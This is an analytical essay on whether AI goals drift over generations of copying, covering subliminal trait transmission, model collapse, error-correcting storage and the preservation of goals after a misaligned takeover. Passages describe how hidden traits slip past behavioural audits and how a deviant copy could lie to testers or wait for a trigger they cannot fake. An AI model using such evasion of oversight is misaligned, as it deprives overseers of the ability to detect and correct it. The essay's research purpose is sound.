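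Trained models can also score equally well on standard tests but behave differently elsewhere, a problem that D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) drew attention to in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained eight copies of a language model to prefer owls, changing only the random seed, which determined the examples each copy saw and the starting values for its training. All eight then mentioned owls in every reply when asked to choose an animal. But when asked to continue lists of numbers without using words, the copies varied widely, following this rule in between 1.5 and 96.5 per cent of their replies.

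### Why chains of learners end at their own bias

An AI that trained its successors by example would pass on its goals through learning. Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, analysed chains in which each learner sees only the previous learner's behaviour. Their learners are Bayesian, meaning they start with expectations and adjust them to the evidence using the rules of probability.

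Suppose each AI watches its predecessor make N choices between spheres and cubes, then makes N choices of its own for its successor to watch. It sees x cubes. Before it saw anything, its expectations were as strong as if it had already seen c cubes and s spheres. Its estimate of how often to build cubes is then

(x + c) / (N + c + s).

If N is ten, c and s are both 1, and the predecessor built ten spheres, the estimated chance of a cube is 1/12. The new AI therefore has a 58 per cent chance of building at least one cube, although it has never seen one. An AI that reproduced the observed proportions exactly would build none.

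*Words as alleles* (2010) shows that chains of this kind are mathematically equivalent to the Wright–Fisher model of drift. The "population" consists of the N choices that pass from one learner to the next, and the learner's expectations play the part of copying errors. Rearranging the formula gives an error rate of c/(N + c + s) towards cubes and s/(N + c + s) towards spheres. As with any biased errors, the average share of cubes settles at the first rate divided by the sum of the two, which here is

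c / (c + s).

This is the share of cubes that the learners expected before they saw any evidence. Each learner mixes its expectations with what it sees, and its successor sees only the result. The influence of the original choices shrinks at every step, when it is multiplied by N/(N + c + s), while each new learner starts with the same expectations.

The table shows the average share of cubes in chains that start with only spheres. In every case, the learners' expectations are as strong as two observations.

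| Generation | Expect 50% cubes, see 10 choices | Expect 90% cubes, see 10 choices | Expect 90% cubes, see 1,000 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 15% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 42% | 75% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 50% | 90% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 90% | 78% |

More examples slow the change but don't alter where it ends. Chance still affects each chain, so two chains with identical learners can differ at any given time. But the long-run average would be the same regardless of chance, so the movement towards the learners' bias is not drift, although drift occurs alongside it.

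The bias can be too weak to notice in a single learner. Reali and Griffiths had people learn made-up words for objects and then pass them on. The first generation's answers showed no preference for using one word consistently, but after a few generations the preference was obvious. Someone who tested only an AI's immediate successor could miss a bias that would dominate after a hundred successors.

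### Texts passed along a chain

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) looked for this kind of directional change in language models. A model rephrased a text written by a person, continued it or took inspiration from it. Another instance of the same model then did the same with the result, and so on for 50 steps. The researchers ran five of these chains for each combination of six models, three tasks and 20 starting texts. At every step they measured the text's length, difficulty, positivity and toxicity (how rude or disrespectful it was).

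They then tested how well a text's starting score predicted its final score. If texts that start 10 points apart end only 2 points apart, the slope of the relation is 0.2, and something has drawn the texts together. A pure random walk would scatter the texts but leave the slope at about 1. In every combination of model, task and property, the fitted relation implied that texts would converge on a stable value.

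The pull was strongest for toxicity, which quickly fell almost to zero. It was also stronger when models had more freedom, such as when continuing a text rather than rephrasing it. Different models could pull texts in opposite directions. For example, GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini tended to lengthen them.

This experiment is relevant to an AI whose copies rewrite their instructions for the next generation. It provides no evidence about inherited changes in network weights, because the models never changed. The rewritten instructions would probably move towards the wording and content the AI tends to produce. Carefully instructing the copies to rephrase without changing the meaning would slow this movement but might not stop it.

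### Training on a predecessor's output

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported that models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose the rarer parts of what the first model learned, an effect called model collapse. Its simplest form is the same drift as in the ten-copy example.

In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, Riis (2026) proves this for a model that learns only how often each word occurs. If M words sampled from the model replace the whole training text, a word's expected frequency stays the same, but its actual frequency varies by chance, as a variant's share does among M copies. A word that makes up one in 30,000 words has about a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a new text of 30,000 words, and once absent it can't return. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) compares this irreversible loss to Muller's ratchet.

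In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) tested the prediction on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and Melville's *Moby-Dick*, using simple models that predict each word from the previous two. Each generation trained on 30,000 words and punctuation marks, produced partly or entirely by its predecessor. The table shows how many of the rarer words in the first training text remained after 12 generations, averaged over five runs.

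| Training text | Darwin | Melville |
|---|---|---|
| Only the predecessor's output | 20% | 18% |
| 10% fresh human text | 49% | 47% |
| 30% fresh human text | 75% | 73% |
| 50% fresh human text | 86% | 87% |
| All earlier texts kept | 100% | 100% |

The drift formula predicted the final figures in the first four rows to within one percentage point, and Le did not adjust any part of it to fit the results. This is unusually strong support for a neutral model, and it comes from a system in which one generation actually inherits from another.

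A little fresh text helps so much because its effect carries over between generations. Let φ be the share of rare words that fresh text supplies each time, and σ the share of the others that copying passes on. According to Le, the share that survives in the long run is

φ / (1 − (1 − φ)σ).

For Darwin, 10 per cent fresh text supplied about 15 per cent of the rare words. If copying passes on 80 per cent of the others, the formula gives 47 per cent. The last row of the table fits Gerstgrasser and colleagues' 2024 finding that adding generated data to the real data, instead of replacing it, prevents collapse.

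Filtering the output could make the loss worse. When Le kept a random half of the generated text, 20 per cent of Darwin's rare words survived, the same as with no filter. When a filter favoured text that resembled a human reference sample, only 2 per cent survived. The second filter is a form of selection, and auditors who remove whatever looks unusual would act much like it. They would protect a goal's common features but lose rare ones, even if the rare ones were part of the original.

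More capable learners depart from pure drift. Le also repeatedly trained OPT-125m, a small language model already trained on a large body of text, on its own output. After ten generations it retained 59 per cent of the rare words, while drift predicted 33 per cent, probably because every generation started from the same original weights, which could supply words missing from the training text. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* likewise reports that neural networks lost variety more slowly than drift predicts because they gave some probability to items they had never seen, which also preserved false variants.

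These experiments demonstrate inherited drift in words, not goals. The relevant population size is also the amount of training text rather than the number of models, so even a trillion AIs trained on the same small sample would all inherit its accidental omissions.

### Do personality traits drift too?

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) studied traits closer to values. They gave each model one of seven tendencies, including flattery, contempt for humanity and a superstitious belief in luck. They then trained a series of models, each on its predecessor's output, and had another model score the trait from 1 to 100.

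When every new model started from the same original weights, the traits usually held steady or faded. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth round or later, its score rose at least 15 points above that of the first trait-bearing model. When the models trained on free-form documents, traits were amplified in only 12 of 270 trials.

Small samples gave erratic results. In one set of trials, the belief in luck grew stronger when the first model had learned from 24 examples and later models from 30 or 40. When the first model had learned from 26, the belief had almost disappeared by the sixth round. In another set, a mystical tone stayed roughly constant when each model learned from 250 or 1,000 examples. Drift would produce a similar contrast, since it is stronger in small samples.

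Chance is probably not the whole explanation, because the writing usually got worse as traits grew stronger. One model that expressed a growing belief in luck eventually produced little except lucky emojis.

A different training method made traits grow reliably. Each model continued from its predecessor's weights and learned to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's. The training rule favoured whatever distinguished the two, so the change in goals was directional. When the researchers restarted each round from the original weights, most of the growth disappeared.

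### Traits hidden in numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that one model can pass unwanted traits to another even when auditors inspect the training data it produces, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything but numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal, although the replies it was trained on contained only numbers.

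The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained a small add-on to the model's weights, a method called LoRA, but not when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its replies with the system prompt used in training but in only 13 per cent without it, compared with 9 per cent for the original model.

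Vo and colleagues tested whether a hidden trait could last for more than one generation. In each of three lineages, a teacher model with a preference for owls produced 30,000 replies to number tasks. The researchers removed any reply that contained words and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. That copy then served as the teacher for the next one, for ten generations in all.

The teachers mentioned owls in every reply to questions about animals. The first students did so in 56 per cent of replies, the tenth generation in 21 per cent, and the original model in none of 300. Owl training had also shifted the teachers' neural activity in a particular direction from the original model's. The shift in that direction shrank more slowly over the generations than the share of replies mentioning owls. In the tenth generation, it was still about 57 per cent as large as in the teachers.

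A behavioural test could miss a trait that the lineages had kept. Without the system prompt, the three tenth-generation students didn't mention an owl in any of their 180 replies, yet the internal shift was still there for every question. The researchers added each student's shift in turn to the original model's activity. At the strongest setting, the original model mentioned owls in 7 to 35 per cent of its replies, depending on the student, even without the system prompt.

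In a variation with larger add-ons, the teachers mentioned owls in 72 to 83 per cent of their replies to the number tasks. The filter discarded most of these replies, and the next students hardly mentioned owls. This kind of auditing selects against traits that appear in the material it inspects, so the surviving traits will tend to be ones that auditors can't see.

The experiment shows inheritance, but little sign of drift. All three lineages moved back towards the original model, as one would expect if every learner started with the same bias, and they finished close together, with owls in 20, 18 and 25 per cent of replies. But the loss slowed down, whereas the simplest Bayesian chain would lose a constant fraction of the trait in each generation. Ten generations are too few to tell whether the trait would eventually vanish. The researchers also chose two of the three lineages because their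 teachers did well on the number task, so typical lineages might lose the trait sooner.

### Family trees of released models

Developers often make new models from old ones. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. They treated each model's published description, including its licence, languages and intended task, as the equivalent of its DNA.

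If descriptions changed at random, a model should resemble its parent more than it resembles its siblings. If each child has a 15 per cent chance of changing a detail, it matches its parent 85 per cent of the time, but two siblings both keep the parent's version only 72 per cent of the time. Laufer and colleagues instead found that siblings were more alike than parents and children, so the children had evidently tended to change in the same ways.

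The individual traits confirmed this. About 15 per cent of child models had a different licence from their parent. A single ordering of the 20 most common licences matched the direction of 84 per cent of these changes, whereas random changes would match any ordering about half the time. Licences became more permissive, models came to specialise in English, and documentation became shorter. The researchers call these trends drift but attribute them to markets and developers' habits, so the trends are not drift in the population-genetic sense.

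The family trees suggest a small effective population size. IBM's Granite 3.1 model had 18 direct descendants, but only two had descendants of their own. Any accidental feature of those two could pass to all later generations, whatever the reason for their success. The published descriptions can't reveal such features because they record only how developers label a model, not what its weights contain.

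Models' values also change between releases, though the causes are hard to identify. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) finds that successive GPT models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5, converged on a more compact set of values. The direction of change differed between models, and it could be redirected by alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend. These changes look like the result of deliberate choices.

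Other measurements rise and fall from one release to the next. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scores how consistently models handle politically opposed requests. The average was 41 per cent for GPT-4, 65 per cent for GPT-5, 43 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 57 per cent for GPT-5.5. A random walk could produce this pattern, but so could a series of changes in training. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found that the newer model no longer adapted its answers to suit liberal users but still did so for conservatives. According to the study, its data can't explain the change. A new release may also have been trained from scratch, in which case it didn't inherit its predecessor's weights.

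Small changes would be difficult to detect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version gave contradictory answers to a repeated question in 2.8 or 7.0 per cent of cases. It also reviews several studies of change in released models, including one of moral values across editions of 14 models, and points out that none reports the smallest change it could detect.

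Some reported changes involve no inheritance. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that one bias in a model's moral judgements halved within seven weeks, although the model's recorded name stayed the same. The provider may have altered the software that runs the model. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), language models played characters with assigned values, and few characters' values shifted over a series of conversations. The characters left no descendants, so even a large shift would have occurred within a single run. To observe inherited drift in values, researchers would need to start many lineages from the same model, train them under the same rules, and check whether they ended up with different values.

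## Whether error correction removes the errors that drift needs

Drift can make a variant more or less common, but it can't create one. The most serious objection to applying the theory to AI is that an advanced AI could copy itself so accurately that almost no new variants would arise. The rate of neutral change is f0 × u, where f0 is the fraction of heritable errors that escape selection and auditing, and u is the rate at which heritable errors occur. If u is practically zero, so is the rate of neutral change, whatever the value of f0. Natural selection stops improving copying accuracy when the gains become too small to overcome drift, but engineers can keep adding safeguards long after that point.

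Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the fullest case for this objection in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). They use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They argue that AGI would make it possible to store complex goals without losing any information, and to build institutions that pursue those goals for millions and plausibly trillions of years. The full text, Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), is about institutions whose AIs want what the founders wanted, and leaves aside whether a stable institution could exist after a misaligned AI took over. But error correction protects a file whatever it contains, so most of the argument should also apply to an AI that wants spheres.

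Finnveden and colleagues also consider a question related to drift: whether something like a computer virus could evolve by itself among the institution's AIs. They think the institution could make this very unlikely, because evolution depends on copying errors and error correction would remove almost all of them. AIs with different jobs and experiences would still differ somewhat, but Finnveden and colleagues expect supervision to keep those differences small.

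### Voting on every bit

The simplest safeguard is to store each bit several times and go by the majority. Suppose each duplicate has a one-in-a-million chance of failing between repairs, independently of the others. With three duplicates, the majority is wrong only if at least two fail. There are three pairs, so the chance is about 3 × (10^−6)^2, or three in a trillion. With eleven duplicates, at least six have to fail. There are 462 ways to choose six out of eleven, so the chance is about 462 × (10^−6)^6, or 5 × 10^−34.

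The table applies this to a goal that takes up a million bits, with one round of repair per generation.

| Duplicates of each bit | Chance that the vote on one bit goes wrong | Average time between errors in one lineage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 10^−6 | 1 generation |
| 3 | 3 × 10^−12 | 330,000 generations |
| 5 | 10^−17 | 100 billion generations |
| 7 | 3.5 × 10^−23 | 3 × 10^16 generations |
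| 11 | 5 × 10^−34 | 2 × 10^27 generations |

If every error is neutral, the last column also gives the average time between neutral substitutions in a population of any size. Each extra pair of duplicates makes that time roughly 300,000 times longer.

Repetition is a wasteful way to get this protection. Error-correcting codes instead add extra bits that each depend on many of the original ones, which lets a computer reconstruct damaged bits. The noisy-channel theorem implies that, for long enough messages, the chance of an error can be as small as anyone likes while the storage grows only by a small constant factor. The theorem doesn't provide a way to construct such codes, but according to Finnveden and colleagues, the best modern ones come close to the theoretical limit.

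An AI also has to compute without errors, since a mistake in one step can affect all later steps. It can again use voting, by dividing a computation into parts, running each part several times on different hardware and passing the most common result to the next part. To keep the overall risk constant, the hardware for each step only has to grow in proportion to log(w), where w is the number of steps. A computation of a billion billion steps therefore needs about twice as much duplicate hardware per step as one of a billion steps. The total work grows in proportion to w log(w), which is manageable even for enormous computations. Ordinary computers are already so reliable that engineers rarely use this method.

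### A petabyte for a billion years

A small error rate can add up over a very long time. A reader asked how much extra space it would take to keep a petabyte of data (eight million billion bits) intact for a billion years, and Finnveden replied with a rough calculation. It used a failure rate reported for computer memory, about 1.5 failures per 100 billion bits per day, and assumed a vote on every bit once a day.

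Without duplicates, a single bit has only a 0.4 per cent chance of lasting a billion years unchanged. With three duplicates, any one bit is almost certain to survive, but a petabyte would still end up with about two million errors. With five, there is a 99.99 per cent chance that the whole petabyte survives without an error.

That covers stray failures but not accidents that destroy an entire storage site, so Finnveden added backups at five separate sites. Suppose each site has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on any day and someone replaces it within a day. The chance that at least one site is working at all times for a billion years is then about 99.96 per cent. Five duplicates at each of five sites take up 25 times the original space.

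The calculation assumes that somebody supplies electricity and replaces old hardware. A hard drive left untouched for a billion years could lose its magnetism entirely, and no code could recover the data. This assumption seems reasonable because an expanding AI population would have to maintain its hardware anyway. The estimate of the error rate is crude, but seven duplicates would be more than enough even if the true rate were ten times higher.

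### Restoring copies from a reference

A reference copy is a stored original that auditors can use to check and restore other copies. It changes the model of drift more than ordinary auditing does. The earlier calculations counted each reset as the loss of one carrier, which is correct if a copy of another member of the population replaces the carrier. That kind of auditing stops working once a variant has taken over, because only cube-builders are left to replace a cube-builder. A reference copy can turn a cube-builder back into a sphere-builder even if no other sphere-builders exist.

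Let a be the chance per generation that an error changes a preference for spheres into one for cubes, and r the chance that auditors compare a given copy with the reference and restore it. If errors in the other direction are rare, the average share of cube-builders settles at

a / (a + r).

This is the earlier formula for biased errors, with repairs in place of reverse errors, and it doesn't depend on Ne. In the table, errors occur once in a billion copies in either direction, and auditors catch one cube-builder in a million per generation.

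| Ne | Cube-builders, if neighbours' copies replace deviants | Cube-builders, if the reference replaces deviants |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 500,000 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 10 million | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The percentages are long-run averages. A population of a thousand with a reference could still drift to cubes, but it would return to spheres after about a million generations on average. More frequent checks would bring it back sooner.

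Comparing copies with the reference removes even harmless variants, provided that auditors check what each copy contains. They could do this without understanding the goal, by calculating a checksum, a short number that almost any change to a file would alter, and comparing it with the reference's. If they only watch behaviour, r is zero for a cube-builder that acts like the other copies.

Relying on a reference makes any error in it more dangerous, as with a central store that supplies all the copies. If the reference came to contain a preference for cubes, auditors would change every sphere-builder to match it. Voting among many duplicates of the reference could make changes to it extremely rare. A group that took its own reference to a distant star could also send its checksum home to check that nothing had changed on the way.

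### Faults that voting can't see

The figures for voting assume that duplicates fail independently. Suppose that once in a billion repairs, a single fault changes every duplicate of a bit in the same way. Eleven-way voting then fails about once in a billion repairs, the same as three-way voting, and a thousand more duplicates wouldn't help. *What are the odds?* (2025), a paper on existential risk from AI, discusses the same weakness in layers of safety measures using the "Swiss cheese" model. Each layer is a slice with holes, and an accident happens only if it can pass through a hole in every slice. Extra slices add little protection if their holes are in the same place.

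Finnveden and colleagues consider independence a fair assumption for small hardware faults but not for larger events, such as a meteor hitting a computer. They would store everything in many places, so that only a worldwide event could destroy it all. They also expect most large events to be noticeable, because somebody would see them or the system would immediately malfunction. Few such events would cause a hidden change that rarely mattered.

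Faulty repair software could introduce a neutral variant, a hidden change that rarely matters, everywhere at once. If a repair program misread one rare pattern of bits, every site using it could write the same mistake into all its duplicates. Later votes among the duplicates would then preserve the mistake. Using independently written repair programs would make this less likely, since they would probably not all contain the same fault.

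The checking system also has to stay intact. Suppose a fault makes one copy vote among three duplicates instead of eleven. Errors in its million-bit goal then become about 10^22 times as common, but still occur only three times per million generations. If those errors are neutral, the fault doesn't reduce replication, so selection won't remove it. It could spread by drift or, like the DNA-repair defect in the heated bacteria, alongside a useful change. Auditors would have to check that copies still had their safeguards as well as their original goals.

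This seems to start an endless series of checks. *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, a forum post drawing on Forrest Landry's arguments, objects that an AI would need an error checker that stayed perfectly accurate for thousands of years or more, something to check the error checker, "and so on". John von Neumann answered this objection for random hardware faults in the 1950s, when he showed how to build reliable computers from unreliable parts. Even the parts that count the votes can be unreliable, as long as only a small fraction of them fail at once. His method doesn't help against a design mistake that every checker shares.

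The post's other objection is harder to answer. Being able to correct errors at one level of a system doesn't help much with finding them at a higher level, where it is less clear what counts as an error. It is clear whether a bit has flipped, but an AI whose bits are all correct can still misunderstand a situation or reason badly. If the fault arises only while the AI is running, restarting it from the stored original removes the fault. This is harder if the AI has to keep what it has learned.

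### When a perfectly stored goal changes

Suppose every copy has the same stored instruction to build solid spheres. As the copies learn more physics, they have to decide whether a ball of atoms counts as solid when most of it is empty space, and how round a sphere has to be. One might settle on polished steel balls and another on neutron stars. Both copies' instructions would still match the reference bit for bit, but the copies would build very different things.

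Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that error correction can't rule out this kind of change. They say an AI's goals might be cleanly separated from the rest of its thinking, for example by writing them as an explicit formula, so that learning wouldn't affect them. But human values seem to be spread across many intuitions, habits and patterns of thought. If an AI's values are similar, new experiences might occasionally shift them. Even an explicit formula would contain terms, such as "sphere", that the AI would have to apply to the world.

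Whether such a change is drift depends on what would happen if history ran again. If any copy that learned enough physics would choose neutron stars, then learning changes the goal in a predictable direction. If the choice depends on which example a copy happens to meet first, different lineages will go different ways. When copies pass their interpretations on to their successors, these accidents of learning act like copying errors, and the total error rate becomes

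u = u_copying + u_learning.

Voting and error-correcting codes reduce only the first term, the rate of copying errors. If voting cuts copying errors to one every 2 × 10^27 generations but one copy in a million reinterprets its goal each generation, u is still about one in a million. Substitutions in a neutral detail would then occur as fast as if one in every million file copies had an error.

### Resets, supervision and retesting

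A change that a copy acquires through learning affects its successors only if they inherit it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest returning AIs to a well-tested state as often as their work allows. In the example above, a reset every thousand generations would keep the share of copies with an altered interpretation to no more than about 0.1 per cent at any time. Like copying from a fixed master, resetting works because no lineage moves far from the original before starting again.

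But a reset also erases whatever the copy needed to know. For an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original AI and tell them only what they needed to judge the case. It could give each a different summary, with the evidence in a different order, so that the decision depended less on how any one copy learned the facts. The fresh copies could also discuss which summaries to give further copies.

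Some researchers and engineers might need years of experience with a subject. One proposal is to identify the smallest changes that would give a trusted AI the necessary skills, then test the result thoroughly. Other copies that had spent much less time on the subject would have to approve each new design. They might not be able to judge every decision, but they could stop a catastrophic one. They could also watch for changes in a researcher's goals without reading the arguments that caused those changes, since the arguments might change their own goals too.

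These methods could catch a cube-builder that ordinary behavioural audits miss. Testers could simulate the end of the plan and see what the copy builds. A copy that doesn't know its goal contains a random error has no reason to hide the error, so asking it what it wants might be enough. A copy that knew it was different could lie, but its testers would be at least as capable and could try to make the simulation indistinguishable from reality. They could also examine its internal workings.

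Finnveden and colleagues mention a gap in this defence. A copy could plan to change its behaviour only after seeing something that testers can't produce, such as the factors of a certain huge number. For cube-builders, the obvious signal would be the real end of the plan, after billions of years and across many galaxies. Testers could fake an announcement that the plan had ended, but they might not be able to fake all the evidence. Finnveden and colleagues would supervise AIs whenever they met something so unfamiliar, and use tools to read the AIs' goals directly.

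They also suggest majority votes among AIs with slightly different backgrounds, which should eliminate changes that are effectively random. If each of eleven AIs has an independent 1 per cent chance of having changed its interpretation, the chance that most of them have is less than one in a billion. But learning often pushes minds in the same direction, as it did in the chains of language models, and a larger panel can then make the wrong result more likely. If experience gives each AI a 60 per cent chance of preferring neutron stars, a panel of eleven will choose them about 75 per cent of the time and a panel of 101 about 98 per cent.

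A sufficiently cautious institution could guard against changes of this kind by keeping its AIs away from the arguments or information that cause them. At the extreme, it would forbid philosophy or stop all technological and social change. A population of sphere-builders could probably do without philosophy, but it would have to keep learning in order to survive in unfamiliar parts of space, at least until it had perfected its technology.

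Finnveden and colleagues call their case that information can be preserved solid, but they are less certain about goals. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to, but they have no argument that identifies and excludes every source. They are especially confident that a society could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by refusing to change at all. They also think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if it met no alien civilisation, and that their arguments justify giving this a probability of at least 20 per cent. They are judging what a society could achieve if it made the effort, and don't estimate how likely a society is to make it.

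### A billion redesigns

An AI that improves itself takes a greater risk than one that only copies and learns. Yudkowsky's warning about a billion self-modifications, which Tomasik quotes, applies here, but the outcome depends on the risk of each one. An AI has practically no chance of keeping its goal through all of them if each has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting it, but a 99.9 per cent chance if the risk is one in a trillion. Proving each change correct would remove the separate risk that each redesign adds, though Yudkowsky doesn't claim it would remove all risk, since the AI could fail in other ways.

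The total risk over an endless series of redesigns can stay small if the risk of each one falls quickly enough. If the first has a 1 per cent chance of corrupting the goal and each later one is half as risky as the one before, the total risk is about 2 per cent. An AI that became better at checking its own work might reduce its risk in roughly this way. But it would check against its present goal, so once a redesign had changed the goal, better checking would protect the changed version.

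Tomasik doubts that proofs about a successor's goals are practical for AIs made of opaque learned networks. A less intelligent system would also have to verify a more intelligent successor. Competition could make verification harder, since AIs that rushed their redesigns might overtake more careful ones. Better theorem proving would solve only part of the problem, because such a proof needs an exact statement of what the successor's goals should be.

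A statement of an AI's goals may be hard to write if the goals have no single location. Tomasik thinks that a future AI could resemble a society, with many parts that pursue their own aims and no overall goal written down anywhere. Robin Hanson has remarked that AIs might instead keep their values in small, protected modules, and error correction would work very well on such a module. But in another passage that Tomasik quotes, Hanson says that values become harder to isolate in larger and more complex systems, because many different parts influence what the system does. Changes elsewhere in such a system could alter what an AI did even if its values module were perfectly preserved.

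Tomasik points out that people, unlike digital minds, can't make exact copies of themselves or return to an earlier state of mind, which partly explains why institutions that try to preserve traditional values often fail. But human brains change slowly and resemble each other, which may have kept some values stable. Software is much easier to rewrite, so Tomasik expects AI goals to change faster than human ones unless someone works hard to prevent it.

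Tomasik compares goal preservation to a golf ball that rolls around at random until it falls into a hole. The ball then stays there unless something knocks it out, but it may have travelled a long way first. Similarly, an AI population might eventually stop its goals from drifting, but only after they had changed a great deal, and its safeguards would then preserve the changed goals. Tomasik is unsure whether lasting goal preservation will happen and leans towards thinking it is hard.

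### Damage that changes no data

A population can also deteriorate while all its files stay perfect. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, asks why we haven't found self-replicating alien spacecraft in our solar system. Each probe would land on an asteroid or moon, build copies of itself and send them to nearby stars. Kowald proposes that imprecise machines build slightly worse machines, which build even worse ones, "without a single bit being changed" in the probes' computers.

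In the model, each generation loses 5 per cent of its function. After n generations, a probe has 0.95^n of the original function left, and it can't reproduce once this falls below 10 per cent, which happens in generation 45. Replication slows down long before that. The time in years to build a new probe is

T = 425 / (S − 0.1),

where S is the share of function that remains. It starts at 500 years and grows without limit as S approaches 0.1. With stars five light years apart and probes that travel at 1 per cent of the speed of light, the first 100 light years take 29,000 years and the next 100 take another 114,000. The probes never get beyond 225 light years.

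The collapse follows from the assumption that each generation is worse than the last. Kowald borrowed the idea from research on ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins, including those in new ribosomes. That research found that errors multiply until the system fails if accuracy is below a critical threshold, but the error rate settles at a stable level if accuracy is above it. Living cells normally stay above the threshold, and Kowald accepts that engineers could build probes that did the same.

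This damage isn't drift in goals, because it pushes every lineage in the same direction and a probe that can no longer build probes has certainly lost fitness. But it could weaken the protection of goals if it affected the hardware that stores and compares them. If each duplicate of a bit had a 10 per cent chance of failing between repairs, eleven-way voting would go wrong about three times in 10,000. Voting therefore depends on physical maintenance, which the AI would have to do with tools that were copies of earlier tools.

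Kowald argues that designers would deliberately build probes below the threshold. Even if the designers had abolished ageing, accidents and disease would limit their lives to perhaps a few thousand years, while a probe would need about 40,000 years to reach a star 200 light years away. More accurate probes would also take longer to build, because they would need more inspections and equipment. The designers would therefore prefer quick results from nearby stars to probes that could reproduce forever.

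This reasoning hardly applies to the sphere-building AI. It plans to wait billions of years before building anything, so a design that failed after 45 generations would ruin the plan. Finnveden makes a similar point about agents that always want more resources. Most resources are in space, so these agents would have a strong reason to avoid unwanted changes in their values, even if that took more storage. An AI that cared mainly about the near future might decide differently.

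Competition could still discourage accurate copying. The reader who asked about the petabyte also wondered whether using 96 per cent of a civilisation's storage for duplicates would make it weaker than its rivals. Finnveden answered that protecting all data this way would take a lot of storage, but protecting a few crucial files would take little. But random errors might split a civilisation into quarrelling factions that a united enemy could easily defeat. In that case, even a civilisation that didn't care about keeping its values would want to prevent errors.

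That argument covers errors that do harm, but a copy could protect its engines and its ability to cooperate while no longer protecting the details of its final goal. Suppose the goal takes up a billionth of a copy's resources, and storing it 25 times over takes up another 24 billionths. If replication falls in the same proportion, selection will favour copies without the extra storage once Ne exceeds about 20 million. Auditors could cancel that advantage by catching about one in 40 million of these copies each generation, but they would have to look for missing safeguards, even in copies whose goals were still intact.

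## How much goals would change over a billion years

One calculation can bring together the rate of copying errors, saturation and population size. Nobody has measured its inputs for an AI, so each of the following is an assumption:

- The goal contains a million bits of detail that neither selection nor policing affects.
- Every lineage goes through one copying step a year for a billion years.
- At each step, every bit has the same small chance, u, of flipping, whatever happens to the others.
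- Flips are equally common in both directions, and later copies inherit them.

After t steps, a bit differs from the original with probability ½(1 − e^(−2ut)). Biologists use the same model for DNA. *Toric Geometry of the Cavender-Farris-Neyman Model with a Molecular Clock* (Coons and Sullivant, 2018) applies it to switches between two chemical classes of DNA letter, also assuming equal rates in both directions.

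| Heritable error rate (u) | Share of bits that differ | Expected number of changed bits | Chance that a lineage keeps every bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−9 | 43% | 432,000 | Practically nil |
| 10^−15 | One in a million | 1 | 37% |
| 10^−30 | One in 10^21 | 10^−15 | Practically certain |

At an error rate of 10^−9, the goal is close to saturation, where half the bits differ. Living things have error rates of about this size. *Evolution of the highest fidelity DNA replication systems* (Baehr and Call, 2026) gives the chance that a letter of human DNA mutates as 1.2 in 100 million per generation. With a generation of about 27 years, that is nearly half of 10^−9 per year. Computers could have far lower error rates. In the earlier voting example, five duplicates of each bit were enough to bring the rate below 10^−15, and eleven were enough to bring it below 10^−30.

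The error rate that changes one bit is only a million times lower than the rate that brings the goal close to saturation. In the voting example, one or two extra pairs of duplicates could therefore reduce the loss from most of the goal to almost none of it. A partial loss, such as a tenth of the bits, would require an error rate within a fairly narrow range.

### Changing one input at a time

The next table gives the expected number of changed bits when only one assumption changes. So far, all million bits have been neutral, so the neutral fraction, f0, has been 1.

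| Changed assumption | u = 10^−9 | u = 10^−15 | u = 10^−30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 432,000 | 1 | 10^−15 |
| One copying step an hour | 500,000 | 8,700 | 9 × 10^−12 |
| One copying step every thousand years | 1,000 | 0.001 | 10^−18 |
| Only 1% of the bits are neutral (f0 = 0.01) | 4,320 | 0.01 | 10^−17 |
| A trillion years | 500,000 | 1,000 | 10^−12 |

As long as only a small fraction of the bits have changed, doubling any of these inputs doubles the number of changed bits. The error rate matters most because its plausible values cover the widest range. The three error rates in the table span a factor of 10^21, while going from a billion years to a trillion multiplies the number of changes by at most a thousand.

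The universe may not last another trillion years. *The Lifespan of our Universe* (Luu, Qiu and Tye, 2025) fitted a model with changing dark energy to recent astronomical surveys. In the best-fitting version, the universe collapses when it is 33 billion years old, about 19 billion years from now. A fairly wide range of other values also fits the data, so this is far from a firm prediction. If it is right, the extra time could raise the expected number of changes at 10^−15 from one to about 19.

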